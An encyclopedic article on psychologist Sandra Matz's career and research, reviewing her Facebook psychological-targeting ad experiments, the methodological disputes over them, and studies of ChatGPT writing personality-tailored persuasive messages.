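# Sandra Matz: career, research and public role

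## From Freiburg to a professorship at Columbia

Sandra Matz is a German psychologist and computational social scientist who studies human behavior by analyzing very large data sets. She is the Lulu Chow Wang Professor of Business at Columbia Business School in New York. Her best-known work is on inferring people's personalities from their online and financial records, and on how companies and campaigns can use that knowledge to persuade them. She led a series of advertising experiments on Facebook, published in 2017, and has since tested whether generative AI can write persuasive messages tailored to individual readers. Her book *Mindmasters* (2025) presents the field to a general audience. According to her Columbia Business School faculty page, she has published more than fifty peer-reviewed papers in ten years.

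### Freiburg and Cambridge

Matz started a psychology degree at the University of Freiburg in October 2009. She was in the first generation of her family to attend university. She told Allen (2021), in *2021 Best 40-Under-40 Professors*, an interview for the business-school news site Poets&Quants, that she had not planned to do a doctorate, let alone stay in academia. She changed her mind during a year at Cambridge on a scholarship, where, she said, she "fell in love with research", particularly the question of how large data sets might help explain people's daily experiences.

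*Curriculum Vitae* (Matz, 2026) dates that year from October 2011 to July 2012, when she was a visiting student in politics, psychology and sociology. She then returned to Freiburg and finished her bachelor's degree, with distinction, in August 2013. For her thesis, "Tell me what you like and I tell you who you are", she developed a questionnaire that measures personality through a person's preferences. Her external supervisor was Michal Kosinski, a psychologist then at Cambridge.

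She joined the Psychometrics Centre, then part of Cambridge's Department of Psychology, for her PhD. She finished in 2017, in July according to the Centre's *Dr Sandra Matz* and in June according to her CV. The German National Academic Foundation, a scholarship body for gifted students, paid for the doctorate. It had supported her since February 2010, in her first year at Freiburg, and gave her $115,000 in all.

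Kosinski and another Cambridge psychologist, David Stillwell, co-authored much of Matz's early work. She names John Rust, the psychologist who directed the Centre, as her doctoral supervisor. Her dissertation, *Psychological Fit in Consumption*, dealt with the match between people's personalities and the things they buy.

### The Psychometrics Centre and myPersonality

Psychometrics is the measurement of psychological characteristics such as ability and personality, usually with questionnaires. Researchers at the Centre designed tests, checked that the tests measured what they were meant to, and built Concerto, an open-source platform for running tests online. By the time Matz arrived, some of them had begun studying whether the data people produce in everyday life could replace a questionnaire.

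The personality model behind most of this work is the Big Five, the standard one in psychology. It describes a person by five traits:

- openness, or curiosity and a taste for new ideas
- conscientiousness, or orderliness and self-discipline
- extraversion, or sociability and energy
- agreeableness, or warmth and willingness to cooperate
- neuroticism, or proneness to worry and low moods

Each trait is a scale, and most people score near the middle. In this literature, "an extravert" therefore means someone who scores higher than most.

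Stillwell launched myPersonality, a Facebook application, in 2007, while he was still a student. It attracted users by giving them a genuine personality test with immediate results. Users could also agree to share their Facebook profile data for research. Kosinski soon joined him in running the project, and by the time it closed in 2012 more than six million people had taken a test. Stillwell later became academic director of the Psychometrics Centre and a professor at Cambridge's business school. Kosinski, who took his doctorate at Cambridge and served as the Centre's deputy director, moved to Stanford's Graduate School of Business.

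The application was so useful because it gave researchers each consenting user's test scores alongside that user's digital footprints, the records people leave when they use technology. On Facebook, these include posts and Likes, which users click to publicly endorse a band, a brand or a hobby. Card payments are also digital footprints, and Matz later worked with them.

With both kinds of data, researchers can ask whether people who like a given page differ in personality from everyone else. Kosinski, Stillwell and Thore Graepel did this for about 58,000 volunteers in *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013). Users who liked Hello Kitty, the Japanese cartoon brand, tended to score high on openness and low on conscientiousness. One Like is weak evidence about any one person, since plenty of orderly people like Hello Kitty, but a statistical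 model can combine evidence from many Likes. The study's model predicted openness scores nearly as accurately as an earlier sitting of the same personality test would. Researchers can train such a model on people who took the test, then apply it to people who never did.

Matz made her name studying psychological targeting, in which a persuader infers people's psychological traits from their digital footprints and then tailors messages to those traits. A travel company might show sociable customers a crowded beach bar and quieter ones an empty cove. Personalized persuasion is a broader term for matching messages to people's psychological profiles, including profiles drawn from questionnaires. A study that gives its participants a questionnaire therefore tests the persuasion but not whether traits can be inferred from digital footprints.

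Matz was working on advertising early in her doctorate. In July 2014 DataIQ, a British organization for the data industry, gave her its New Talent Award. According to the Cambridge Psychometrics Centre, she received it for investigating how the Big Five could make Facebook advertising more effective, three years before her main experiments appeared in a journal. In 2015 she and Kosinski shared a $25,000 innovation award from the consulting firm Accenture. That year she was also second author, after Kosinski, of an article in *American Psychologist* on the practical and ethical problems of using Facebook for research. Their co-authors included Stillwell and Sam Gosling, a personality psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin.

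She spent parts of 2016 with two of these collaborators. Kosinski hosted her at Stanford from April to June, and she was in Austin with Gosling from September to December.

### The move to a business school

Personality psychology PhDs ordinarily look for posts in psychology departments, and Matz told Allen that she had not thought of business schools until a friend mentioned applying for positions in marketing. The deadlines were three weeks away, so she "scrambled together" her materials and sent them to a handful of schools.

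Matz's applications did not lead to a marketing job, which she attributed to knowing little about business schools at the time. She lists marketing seminars at ESADE in Barcelona, London Business School and Columbia among her talks for 2016. She did join Columbia, but in its Management Division.

Matz has said she preferred a business school because it values practical impact and debate about current social problems as well as theory. She said this four years afterward, to a publication that was honoring her as a business-school teacher, and she said she became convinced only during the application process. Her explanation does fit her doctoral work, since her dissertation was about consumption and she was already studying advertising campaigns.

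### Posts at Columbia

Matz became an assistant professor of management in July 2017, spent April and May 2018 as a visiting professor of marketing at University College Dublin, and became an associate professor in July 2020. Her associate professorship was named after David W. Zalaznick. Allen was using that title for her by May 2021, and Matz's latest CV lists it for the whole period since July 2020.

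Matz received tenure, a permanent appointment, four years after her promotion to associate professor, though at many American universities the two come together. In the 2021 interview, she described the pressure of that period, saying that extra help for students takes time away from research, which was "going to really determine" her academic future. She added that she had been vocal about this and wanted to change it for younger faculty.

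Matz was one of five Columbia Business School professors to receive tenure in 2024, according to the university's *Business School Faculty Tenured in 2024*. The university named her study of startup founders' personalities as a key publication. It also mentioned her work on psychological targeting, both as a way to make persuasion more effective and in connection with privacy and limits on manipulation.

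Matz next received the Lulu Chow Wang professorship, most likely in the middle of 2025. That spring, an article on the Canadian telecommunications news site Cartt.ca, *Tucows announces five board director nominations ahead of annual shareholder meeting*, still used the Zalaznick title. *AI Is Making You Boring*, an article about her research that Columbia Business School published on October 9, 2025, uses the new one. The old title is still in use, even in the CV that Matz dated May 2026. Wang is a 1983 graduate of the business school and a longstanding member of its Board of Overseers, according to Columbia University's *Lulu Chow Wang*.

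Matz also directs the Center for Advanced Technology and Human Performance at Columbia. The evidence for this comes mostly from short biographies on outside sites, including Built In's *Sandra Matz* and Salon's *Dr. Sandra Matz*. Neither her faculty page nor the list of appointments in her CV mentions the post. She held it by spring 2025, when Cartt.ca mentioned it in a report.

That report concerned her nomination to the board of Tucows, an internet company based in Toronto. She has been a director since May 2025, according to Tucows' *Sandra Matz*, and Tucows (2026) announced her re-election after the shareholders' meeting of June 2, 2026. Columbia requires its business faculty to disclose outside activities that might present a conflict of interest, and Matz lists the Tucows seat and advisory roles at six other companies.

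### Teaching

Most of Matz's teaching has had little to do with digital data. Of the 28 course sections she lists from spring 2018 to fall 2023, 19 were Managerial Negotiations, nearly all of them for MBA students. Seven were Lead: People, Teams and Organizations, part of the MBA's compulsory core. The other two were doctoral seminars, one of which, Big Data in Organizational Behavior, was close to her own research.

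Her faculty page lists two other courses, Executive Ethics and Digital Foresight. Digital Foresight probably grew out of a $10,000 grant she received from the school's Bernstein Center in 2024 to develop materials for a class on strategic foresight. *Apple's Privacy Paradox*, a 2023 teaching case she wrote with Dan Wang and Jerry Kim, also reflects her research interests. Students have to decide whether App Tracking Transparency, Apple's policy requiring apps to ask users for permission to track them, is good strategy for the company.

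Matz reports student ratings of 4.6 to 5.0 out of 5, and she received more than two dozen nominations for the Poets&Quants list of business-school professors in 2021. Several comments Allen collected praise how she got everyone to take part, including students attending remotely during the pandemic. When asked how students would describe her grading, she said she would love to say fair but thought it might be "lenient".

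Her doctoral supervision is more closely tied to her research. In her *Curriculum Vitae*, Matz (2023) lists one student whose dissertation she chaired or co-chaired, Heinrich Peters, and nine others on whose committees she sat, at Columbia, Stanford, the Wharton School, Antwerp and Cambridge. Several of them became her co-authors. Peters worked with her on inferring personality with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and Brandon Freiberg worked with her on startup founders. The first-named author in her fields has usually contributed most, but Matz notes that she often lists a graduate student first even when the two of them contributed equally. The order of names on these papers therefore does not reliably show how much each person contributed.

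### Honors

Matz received her main scholarly prize, the SAGE Early-Career Trajectory Award, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology in 2022. Columbia Business School gave her its Dean's Award for Teaching in the Core the same year. Most of her other honors are places on lists compiled by magazines, trade organizations and forums.

| Year | Honor | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| **Scholarly and teaching awards** | | |
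| 2010–2017 | Undergraduate and graduate scholarship | German National Academic Foundation |
| 2016 | Kurt Hahn Scholarship | Kurt Hahn Trust |
| 2022 | SAGE Early-Career Trajectory Award | Society for Personality and Social Psychology |
| 2022 | Dean's Award for Teaching in the Core | Columbia Business School |
| **Media and industry recognition** | | |
| 2014 | New Talent Award | DataIQ |
| 2015, 2016 | Big Data 100 | DataIQ |
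| 2016 | Top 30 Thinkers under 30 | *Pacific Standard* magazine |
| 2019 | Young Pioneer | World Frontiers Forum |
| 2019 | Young Elite 40 under 40 | *Capital* magazine |
| 2021 | Best 40-Under-40 Professors | Poets&Quants |

DataIQ ranks influence among people who use data for marketing in the United Kingdom, while Poets&Quants weighs both teaching and research for its list. Neither list reflects other psychologists' judgment of whether her findings are sound.

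Citations are a better sign of how much other researchers use Matz's work, although they too come from critics as well as followers. In May 2021 Allen put Matz's total on Google Scholar at more than 1,700. Four years later Matz reported 7,009 citations and an h-index of 31, meaning 31 of her publications had each been cited at least 31 times.

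## The Cambridge studies of spending and targeted advertising

In her doctoral research, Matz studied the match between people's personalities and their purchases. With Stillwell and Joe Gladstone, a researcher at Cambridge's business school, she used bank records to find out whether a good match makes people happier.

### Spending that fits

For *Money Buys Happiness When Spending Fits Our Personality* (2016), Matz, Gladstone and Stillwell worked with a multinational bank that emailed a survey to 150,000 customers, of whom 1,013 completed it. The survey measured their Big Five traits with ten questions and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Of these respondents, 90% agreed to let the researchers match their answers to their payments. After dropping people with missing information or too few kinds of purchase, the team had 625 people and 76,863 payments over six months.

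To compare people with purchases, the team sorted the payments into 59 categories and asked 100 online workers to rate the personality of each category as if the category were a person. The workers rated books as introverted and conscientious, and gambling as extraverted, careless and neurotic. The researchers then put people and categories on a common scale and calculated the Euclidean distance between their scores on the five personality traits. A smaller distance meant a better match.

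People spent more on categories that matched their personalities. Someone at the 84th percentile for extraversion spent about £52 a year more on pub nights than someone at the 16th, and the same gap in conscientiousness went with an extra £124 a year on health and fitness. People whose overall purchases suited their personalities also reported being more satisfied with their lives, but the link was weak. The match, income, total spending, age and gender together explained about 1% of the differences in life satisfaction. When the researchers also accounted for the traits of the people and of their purchases, the link fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). They reported that fit mattered more than income, but income had no detectable link to satisfaction in this sample.

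Satisfied people may be better at buying what suits them, so the team also ran an experiment. They randomly assigned 79 students, chosen for high or low extraversion, a £7 voucher for either a bookshop or a bar, and measured their mood before and afterward. Introverts felt better with the book voucher and worse with the bar voucher, while extraverts were about equally happy with either. The experiment provides causal evidence, but only for one trait and two products.

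Boyce, Daly and colleagues (2017), in *Money may buy happiness, but often so little that it doesn’t matter*, objected to the size of the effect. Matz, Gladstone and Stillwell (2017), in *In a World of Big Data, Small Effects Can Still Matter*, replied that their critics had misunderstood the question, which was about what people buy, not how much they spend. They also reported a simulation to show that a statistical artifact proposed by the critics did not explain the result, and argued that small effects can be valuable if they are reliable.

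That last argument applies better to a company than to a shopper. A retailer that recommends products to millions of customers might make many of them slightly happier at little cost, but the link is too weak to guide any one person's spending. In the original paper, Matz and colleagues warned against basing advice on the bank data, but they thought the voucher experiment could support such advice.

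### How a Like stood in for a trait

Matz's best-known paper, *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), reported three Facebook advertising campaigns that together reached about 3.7 million people. She wrote it with Kosinski, Stillwell and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School, and it appeared in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Laboratory studies had already suggested that messages persuade better when they fit the recipient's personality. But those studies relied on questionnaires, which no advertiser can give to millions of people before a campaign.

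Facebook did not let advertisers choose an audience by personality, but it did let them choose one by Likes. For the first campaign, which concerned extraversion, the team used this as a way around the problem:

1. For each Like in the myPersonality data, they averaged the extraversion scores of everyone who had clicked it.
2. They kept only Likes with at least 400 users, and only those whose users were close to average on the other four traits. Otherwise a difference between the audiences might have come from, say, neuroticism.
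3. They picked the eight Likes with the highest average extraversion and the eight with the lowest, out of those that Facebook offered to advertisers. "Making People Laugh" was on the extraverted list and "Stargate" on the introverted one.
4. They entered each list into Facebook's advertising tool, which limited the ads to people associated with at least one Like on the list.

A single Like was therefore the only measure of each person's personality, and it was a rough one. People who had clicked the extraverted Likes scored on average about half a standard deviation above the mean, while those who had clicked the introverted ones scored only a fifth of a standard deviation below it. (About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.) Many women in the "introverted" audience must therefore have been more outgoing than average. Matz and colleagues argued that this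 made their results conservative, since a profile based on a person's full history would be more accurate. They also warned that Likes go out of date. *Game of Thrones*, they suggested, might have indicated introversion when the series began in 2011, but less so once it had a mass audience.

### The beauty campaign

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women in the UK aged 18 to 40 for seven days. Designers made five ads for extraverts and five for introverts, and 38 women who rated the ads saw the intended difference. The team then showed both kinds of ad to an extraverted audience and an introverted one, so each audience saw ads that matched its personality and mismatched ads written for the opposite personality.

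Using all four combinations rules out two simple explanations. Introverts might shop online more than extraverts, or one set of ads might be better, but either difference would raise sales in both a matched and a mismatched group.

Matched ads reached 1,576,505 people and led to 238 purchases, while mismatched ads reached 1,553,488 people and led to 152. The matched ads' purchase rate was 1.54 times that of the mismatched ads, but the difference was only about five purchases per 100,000 people (15.1 against 9.8).

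The ratio is more useful to the retailer, because it spent nearly the same amount on each kind of ad. Its advertising cost per purchase was about £8 with matched ads and nearly £13 with mismatched ones. The difference of five per 100,000 is more informative for someone worried about mass manipulation, since more than 99.9% of the people the matched ads reached bought nothing.

Most of the gain came from introverts, who bought at nearly twice the rate when the ad matched their personality (15.9 purchases per 100,000 against 8.1). Among extraverts the figures were 14.4 and 11.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

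About 0.33% of people in each group clicked, so the extra sales came after the click. About 4.6% of clicks on matched ads led to a purchase, compared with 3.0% for mismatched ads. It is strange for an ad to have its effect at that stage, because the customer was already looking at the retailer's website. Perhaps the matched ads attracted women who were more likely to want the products, or perhaps Facebook showed those ads to such women in the first place.

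### The two game campaigns

The second campaign advertised a crossword app in the United States and used openness instead of extraversion. It ran for twelve days on Facebook, Instagram and Facebook's wider advertising network. This time the matched ads drew both more clicks and more installs. The extra installs came entirely from people low in openness, who installed the app more than twice as often after a matched ad as after a mismatched one. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after the mismatched ad, though chance could explain that difference.

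The third campaign, for a bubble shooter game, had a simpler design. The company already advertised to American women aged 35 and over who had connections to similar games. The team used myPersonality to find that players of those games were introverted on average. They compared the company's usual text ("Ready? FIRE! Grab the latest puzzle shooter now!") with a quieter one ("Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"). The quieter text did better. The campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the quieter text might simply have been the better ad, although Matz and colleagues reported a supplementary analysis suggesting that this was not the whole explanation.

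The table gives the results for all three. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the ads. For events this rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two rates. The ranges in parentheses show the statistical uncertainty.

| Campaign | People reached | Clicks | Purchases or installs | Odds ratio for clicks | Odds ratio for purchases or installs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | 10,346 | 390 purchases | 1.00 (0.96–1.04) | 1.54 (1.25–1.90) |
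| Crossword app | 84,176 | 1,130 | 500 installs | 1.38 (1.22–1.56) | 1.31 (1.09–1.58) |
| Bubble shooter game | 534,250 | 3,367 | 1,837 installs | 1.30 (1.22–1.40) | 1.15 (1.05–1.27) |

The paper's text gives 3,173 clicks for the bubble shooter, but the clicks it lists for the two ads add up to 3,367.

### The dispute over clicks

Byron Sharp, a marketing researcher at the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute in Australia, and colleagues argued in a letter to *PNAS* that these results refuted the case for psychological targeting. In the institute's *Advertising Got Micropersonal*, Sharp noted that click rates were low overall and that the ad with the highest rate was designed for extraverts but had been opened by more introverts. This fits the beauty campaign, where introverts clicked on the extraverted ads slightly more often than on the introverted ones.

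The click rates look better for targeting across all three campaigns. Of the two ads each audience saw, the matched or tailored one had the higher rate in four cases out of five. In one of those four, extraverts in the beauty campaign, the lead was about one click per 10,000 people, and introverts clicked more often on the mismatched ad by almost exactly the same margin.

In *Reply to Sharp et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected the criticism and maintained that the effects were robust. Targeting failed in the beauty campaign when measured by clicks alone, but a retailer earns its money from purchases. The difference in sales is too large to attribute to chance, although its cause is harder to establish.

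### Who chose the people who saw each ad?

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) pointed out in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that the campaigns did not randomly assign users to ads. Matz's team chose the audiences, but which members of an audience saw which ad was determined by Facebook's delivery system, which favors people who seem likely to respond. The people who saw matched ads may therefore have already differed from those who saw mismatched ads.

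An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the result. Suppose some women in an audience are keen online shoppers, and 30 per 100,000 of them buy whichever ad they see, compared with 5 per 100,000 of the other women. If keen shoppers make up 40% of the women who see the matched ad but only 20% of those who see the mismatched ad, the purchase rates will be 15 and 10 per 100,000. That is close to the gap in the beauty campaign, even though the two ads are equally persuasive. Showing both kinds of ad to both audiences does not solve this problem, because the system can pick a different mix of people for each of the four combinations.

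In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team agreed that delivery algorithms could threaten the validity of field studies in general, but considered them highly unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The original analysis gives them some support, since the effects held when the team adjusted for age in the beauty campaign and for age and gender in the crossword campaign. But Facebook knew far more than that about its users, and the team could not adjust for the rest. In the crossword campaign, the ad for people high in openness also reached 29,277 people in its matched audience but only 8,926 in the other. The delivery system might account for that gap, as might differences in budget or audience size.

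Later research has made the objection more serious. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that Facebook's system can skew an ad's audience in ways the advertiser did not intend. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, found that when an advertiser compares two ads in an A/B test, this skew can exaggerate or understate the difference between them, or even make the worse ad look better. They call the problem "divergent delivery". Their earlier draft (Braun and Schwartz, 2021) listed the letter by Eckles and colleagues among the works that had already discussed it.

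The problem is also common. Moakler, Gordon and Hill (2025), one of whom had co-written the 2018 letter, examined 181,890 A/B tests on the platforms of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and found clear differences between the audiences of competing ads. They found no meaningful imbalance in 3,204 "lift" tests, which measure an ad's effect by withholding it from a comparison group.

Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative*, cite the 2017 paper as part of a literature that does not separate the effect of an ad's content from that of the delivery system, and they designed an experiment that does. In one condition, users saw the ordinary ad, but Meta's system also received the signal from a version with text aimed at women. This raised the share of women in the audience by 2.07 percentage points. Making the text visible lowered the share by 0.68 points. An ordinary A/B test would have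 shown only the net rise of 1.39 points, and the advertiser would have credited all of it to the ad's content.

Pal and Susarla measured who saw the ad, not who bought anything, and none of these researchers reran Matz's campaigns. Facebook could have produced a 54% difference in sales only by delivering the matched ads to people considerably more likely to buy, and nobody has shown that it did. But researchers can no longer treat this as a remote possibility, and the 2017 data cannot rule it out.

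According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), a summary of Braun and Schwartz's work, advertisers can still use A/B tests to predict which ad will do best on the same platform with the same settings. By that standard, Matz and her co-authors have decent evidence that matched ads can outperform mismatched ones on Facebook. But their main claim was that fitting the message to the person changed what people did. To establish that psychological effect, researchers would need to randomly assign the message each person sees.

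### Privacy and Cambridge Analytica

The campaigns raised a privacy problem regardless of how well the ads sold products. Facebook reported only totals, so the researchers never saw data on any individual recipient. But Matz and colleagues pointed out that a company could aim an ad at people whose Likes suggest introversion, and anyone who followed the link would unknowingly reveal that trait. Privacy rules that focus on how personal data is collected would not cover this.

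They thought the technique could do good, for example by directing people with early signs of depression toward help, but could also be abused, for example by targeting casino ads at people prone to gambling. They also mentioned press reports that one 2016 US presidential campaign had used psychological profiles of millions of citizens to discourage some of them from voting, but said it was uncertain whether the reports were true. The passage does not name Cambridge Analytica, but one of the two articles it cites is the *Guardian*'s "Did Cambridge Analytica influence the Brexit vote and the US election?"

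Cambridge Analytica was a private political consulting firm, not part of the University of Cambridge. None of the four authors listed the firm as an affiliation, and only Stillwell was still at the university when the paper appeared. The ethics committee of Cambridge's psychology department approved the research, and the authors declared that they received no compensation for working on the campaigns. They chose consumer products because these were relatively uncontroversial, so the results are not direct evidence that targeted ads can change how people vote or keep them from voting.

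## Research at Columbia, from startup founders to AI agents

At Columbia, Matz continued to measure personality through digital footprints but applied the method to questions well beyond advertising. She also gained new collaborators, several of them at the business school.

In a 2023 study, Matz and Brandon Freiberg examined whether founders' personalities predict how their startups fare. They used software to estimate the Big Five traits of about 10,500 founders from their tweets, and took each company's history from Crunchbase, an online database of startups. Conscientious founders were more likely to raise early funding, but once funded, their startups were less likely to be sold or go public. Founders high in neuroticism did worse on every measure. Columbia Business School's summary says neuroticism "hurts an entrepreneur at every stage", but the study's correlations do not establish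 that neuroticism caused the worse results.

Erica Bailey and Sheena Iyengar of Columbia and Wu Youyou of Northwestern University joined Matz to study whether people are happier when they are themselves online. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* (Bailey, Matz and colleagues, 2020) compared how 10,560 myPersonality users described themselves with the personality a computer model inferred from their Likes or posts. Users whose two profiles were closer reported greater life satisfaction, although the match explained only about 1% of the differences in satisfaction between people. The team then asked 90 students and social media users to post authentically for one week and in an idealized way for another. Participants reported better moods after their authentic week, but no greater life satisfaction, and after the first week those who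 had started with authentic posts did not differ from those who had started with idealized ones. The pandemic closed the lab before the team could recruit the 200 people it wanted.

Matz studied climate attitudes with Malcolm MacIver of Northwestern and Moran Cerf, whom Columbia Business School describes as a neuroscientist by training and an academic director in its executive education program. For *Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming* (2023), they gave people $20 to bet on events such as next month's temperatures. Betting had no overall effect on concern among 143 believers and skeptics. In a second study, the team analyzed 664 people who had placed at least 15 bets. Those who bet on the climate ended up slightly more concerned than those who bet on sports and entertainment (by 0.08 standard deviations). The gain in knowledge was larger, at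 1.58 more correct answers out of 20, according to the team's manuscript, *Participating in a climate prediction market can increase concern about global warming*.

### ChatGPT as a copywriter

In the 2017 advertising campaigns, Matz's team could use Likes to find an audience, but people still had to write each ad. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and her colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could do the writing. Her co-authors were Jacob Teeny, a persuasion researcher at Northwestern's business school; Sumer Vaid; Heinrich Peters; Gabriella Harari of Stanford; and Cerf. They reported seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, but that total counts the 297 people in the last one twice because they had already taken part in earlier ones.

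Matz and her co-authors learned participants' traits from questionnaires, so they tested personalized persuasion, not psychological targeting. They argued that AI could now "close the loop" by inferring people's traits as well as writing the messages, but their experiments tested only the AI-written messages.

The team used one-line prompts to have GPT-3 write ads for people at the high and low ends of four traits. For extraverts, the prompt was "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and for introverts the ending changed to "reserved and quiet". The team left out neuroticism because an ad written for calm people would probably appeal to anxious people too.

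In Study 1a, 120 people rated on an 11-point scale which ad in each pair worked better, then took a Big Five questionnaire. Someone one standard deviation higher in extraversion leaned 0.40 standard deviations further toward the extraverted ad. The figures were 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness. Study 1b repeated the test with 471 people, and the effects for the same three traits were smaller (0.29, 0.16 and 0.20).

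Agreeableness had no significant effect in either study, or in a later test with ads for Nike sneakers. Matz and colleagues suggested two reasons. The more convincing one is that none of the messages mentioned altruism or harmony, which matter to agreeable people. The other is that agreeable people may respond to persuasion of any kind, but participants were rating two ads against each other, which should largely cancel out that tendency. The two ads may also have been too similar, because the team had softened the description of disagreeable people from "quarrelsome" to "competitive".

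Study 2 extended the method beyond the Big Five. ChatGPT wrote appeals for climate action based on five moral values, and participants divided 100 points among the appeals. People who placed more value on loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the matching appeal, but those who placed more value on purity or care did not. The study also tested messages encouraging exercise, written either for people who pursue gains or for people who avoid losses, but matching the message to the person had no significant effect.

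### Telling people that AI wrote the ad

Study 1b also tested whether disclosing the use of AI changed the matching effects. The researchers told one group nothing about where the ads came from, a second that GPT-3 had written them, and a third that GPT-3 had also tailored them to different personalities. The effects did not differ significantly among the groups, but with only about 157 people in each, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

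Larger experiments on warnings point the same way. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed British political ads from Facebook to people with high or low openness scores. Across three studies with a total of 1,767 participants, people rated ads that matched their openness as more persuasive, and a pop-up warning about the targeting made no meaningful difference. The team designed the studies to detect a drop in persuasiveness as small as 5%. The ads were not written by AI, so the result concerns targeting more than AI authorship.

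### From ratings to money

Comparing two ads side by side makes their differences easy to notice, but few people see advertising that way. In Study 3, participants instead rated each message separately on how persuasive it was and how much it interested them in the product or cause. They then said how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician making the appeal.

For Study 4, the team returned to people whose personalities it had measured six to nine months earlier. For each person, it chose whichever of openness, conscientiousness and extraversion was furthest from average and had ChatGPT write ads for that trait. Participants rated these personalized ads and generic ones for the same two products, a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers. ChatGPT had been told not to mention personality traits, but one extravert's ad included the phrase "experience the extraverted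 side of life!"

| Study | People | Message | Rated effectiveness | Money people said they would spend or donate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 192 | iPhone ads | Higher when the ad fit a person's extraversion or openness | $33 more per standard deviation of extraversion; $19 for openness, not significant |
| 3b | 196 | Climate speeches | Higher when the speech fit a person's politics | $2 more per standard deviation of liberalism, for speeches with liberal arguments |
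| 3c | 320 | One iPhone ad and one climate speech each | Higher for matched messages | No significant effect |
| 4 | 297 | Weekend in Rome | 0.43 points higher than the generic ad, out of 7 | $117 more than with the generic ad |
| 4 | 297 | Nike sneakers | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The figures for Study 4 compare people according to which ad they saw first. When the team compared each person's ratings of the two Rome ads, the difference in spending fell to $58.

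Study 3c was a stricter test than 3a or 3b because each person saw only one version of each message and the team had registered its plans in advance. Participants found the matched messages more effective, but matching had no detectable effect on how much they said they would pay. Across the paper, 20 of the 33 effects were statistically significant in the expected direction. The experiments measured opinions and stated intentions, not actual purchases or donations.

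These early results came from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Newer models might write better ads, both personalized and generic, but personalization is useful only if it adds something to a good generic message.

### Does personalization add persuasive power?

Most of the 2024 sub-studies could not show whether personalized ads work better than generic ones, because they compared messages written for different kinds of people. An ad matched to its reader can work better than a mismatched one and still be no better than an ad written for everyone. Only Study 4 included generic ads, and matched ads had a clear advantage over them for one of the two products.

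In a larger political experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*) found no advantage in tailoring messages to readers. They had GPT-4 write messages using up to nine facts about each reader's demographics and politics, then compared readers' views on four issues with those of a control group that saw no message. Generic messages raised support by 6.20 percentage points on average and tailored messages by 4.83, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong attributes raised it by 3.12 points. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader did not reliably help, and on sanctions against China, tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones.

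Personalization looked more useful in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 in short written exchanges. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without them. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage was 22% and not statistically significant. A direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the facts also favored personalization, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.04). The same facts gave human debaters no detectable advantage.

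The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that conversation caused their different results. Neither used personality traits, so they test personalization more broadly than Matz's work does.

Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, came closer to her method. They gave GPT-4 similar personality descriptions and asked it, in Chinese, to promote smartwatches and flu vaccines. Among 189 participants, a matching effect appeared for only one of four combinations of topic and trait. The researchers noticed that the model had changed the ads' substance as well as their style. Its smartwatch ad for people low in openness described health data, calls and payments, while the one for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said much less about what it did.

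They then told GPT-4 which features to mention in every version. With the content fixed, matching effects appeared in most comparisons among 219 new participants, and in 16 of 18 comparisons in a third study of five other topics. In appeals for disaster relief, even agreeableness had an effect on at least one measure.

Xu and colleagues also found that some styles suited a topic whatever the reader's personality. For example, participants as a whole preferred a music festival ad written for extraverts. An organizer who sent introverts a quieter version might therefore lose more by giving up the style that suits a festival than they gained by matching the reader. The team never tested a generic message, so its results are compatible with the null result of Hackenburg and Margetts. Matching can matter when an advertiser has to choose between two slanted ads, even if a matched ad is no better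 than a good ad with no slant.

### When an AI agent makes the choice

In her work on AI agents, Matz studies what happens when a system chooses for people instead of trying to persuade them. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (2025), she and Kimberly Klugescheid and Blaine Horton of Columbia and Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp asked whether agents would make people's choices more alike. The title comes from the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill, who wrote that her automated advisers seemed to want to turn her into a "Basic B", slang for someone with conventional tastes. A revised version adds a controlled experiment to the original analysis of Facebook data.

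The team measured the distinctiveness and diversity of people's choices. Distinctiveness is how much one person's choices differ from other people's, and a set of choices scored higher when its typical item was less popular. Diversity is how varied one person's own choices are, and the team measured it in two ways.

Topical diversity is how evenly the choices are spread across categories such as music and sports. It is measured by normalized Shannon entropy, H = −(Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ k, where pᵢ is the share of choices in category i and k is the number of categories. A score of 0 means that every choice falls in one category, and 1 means an even spread. For psychological diversity, the team looked at whether the chosen Facebook pages attracted followers with similar or different personalities.

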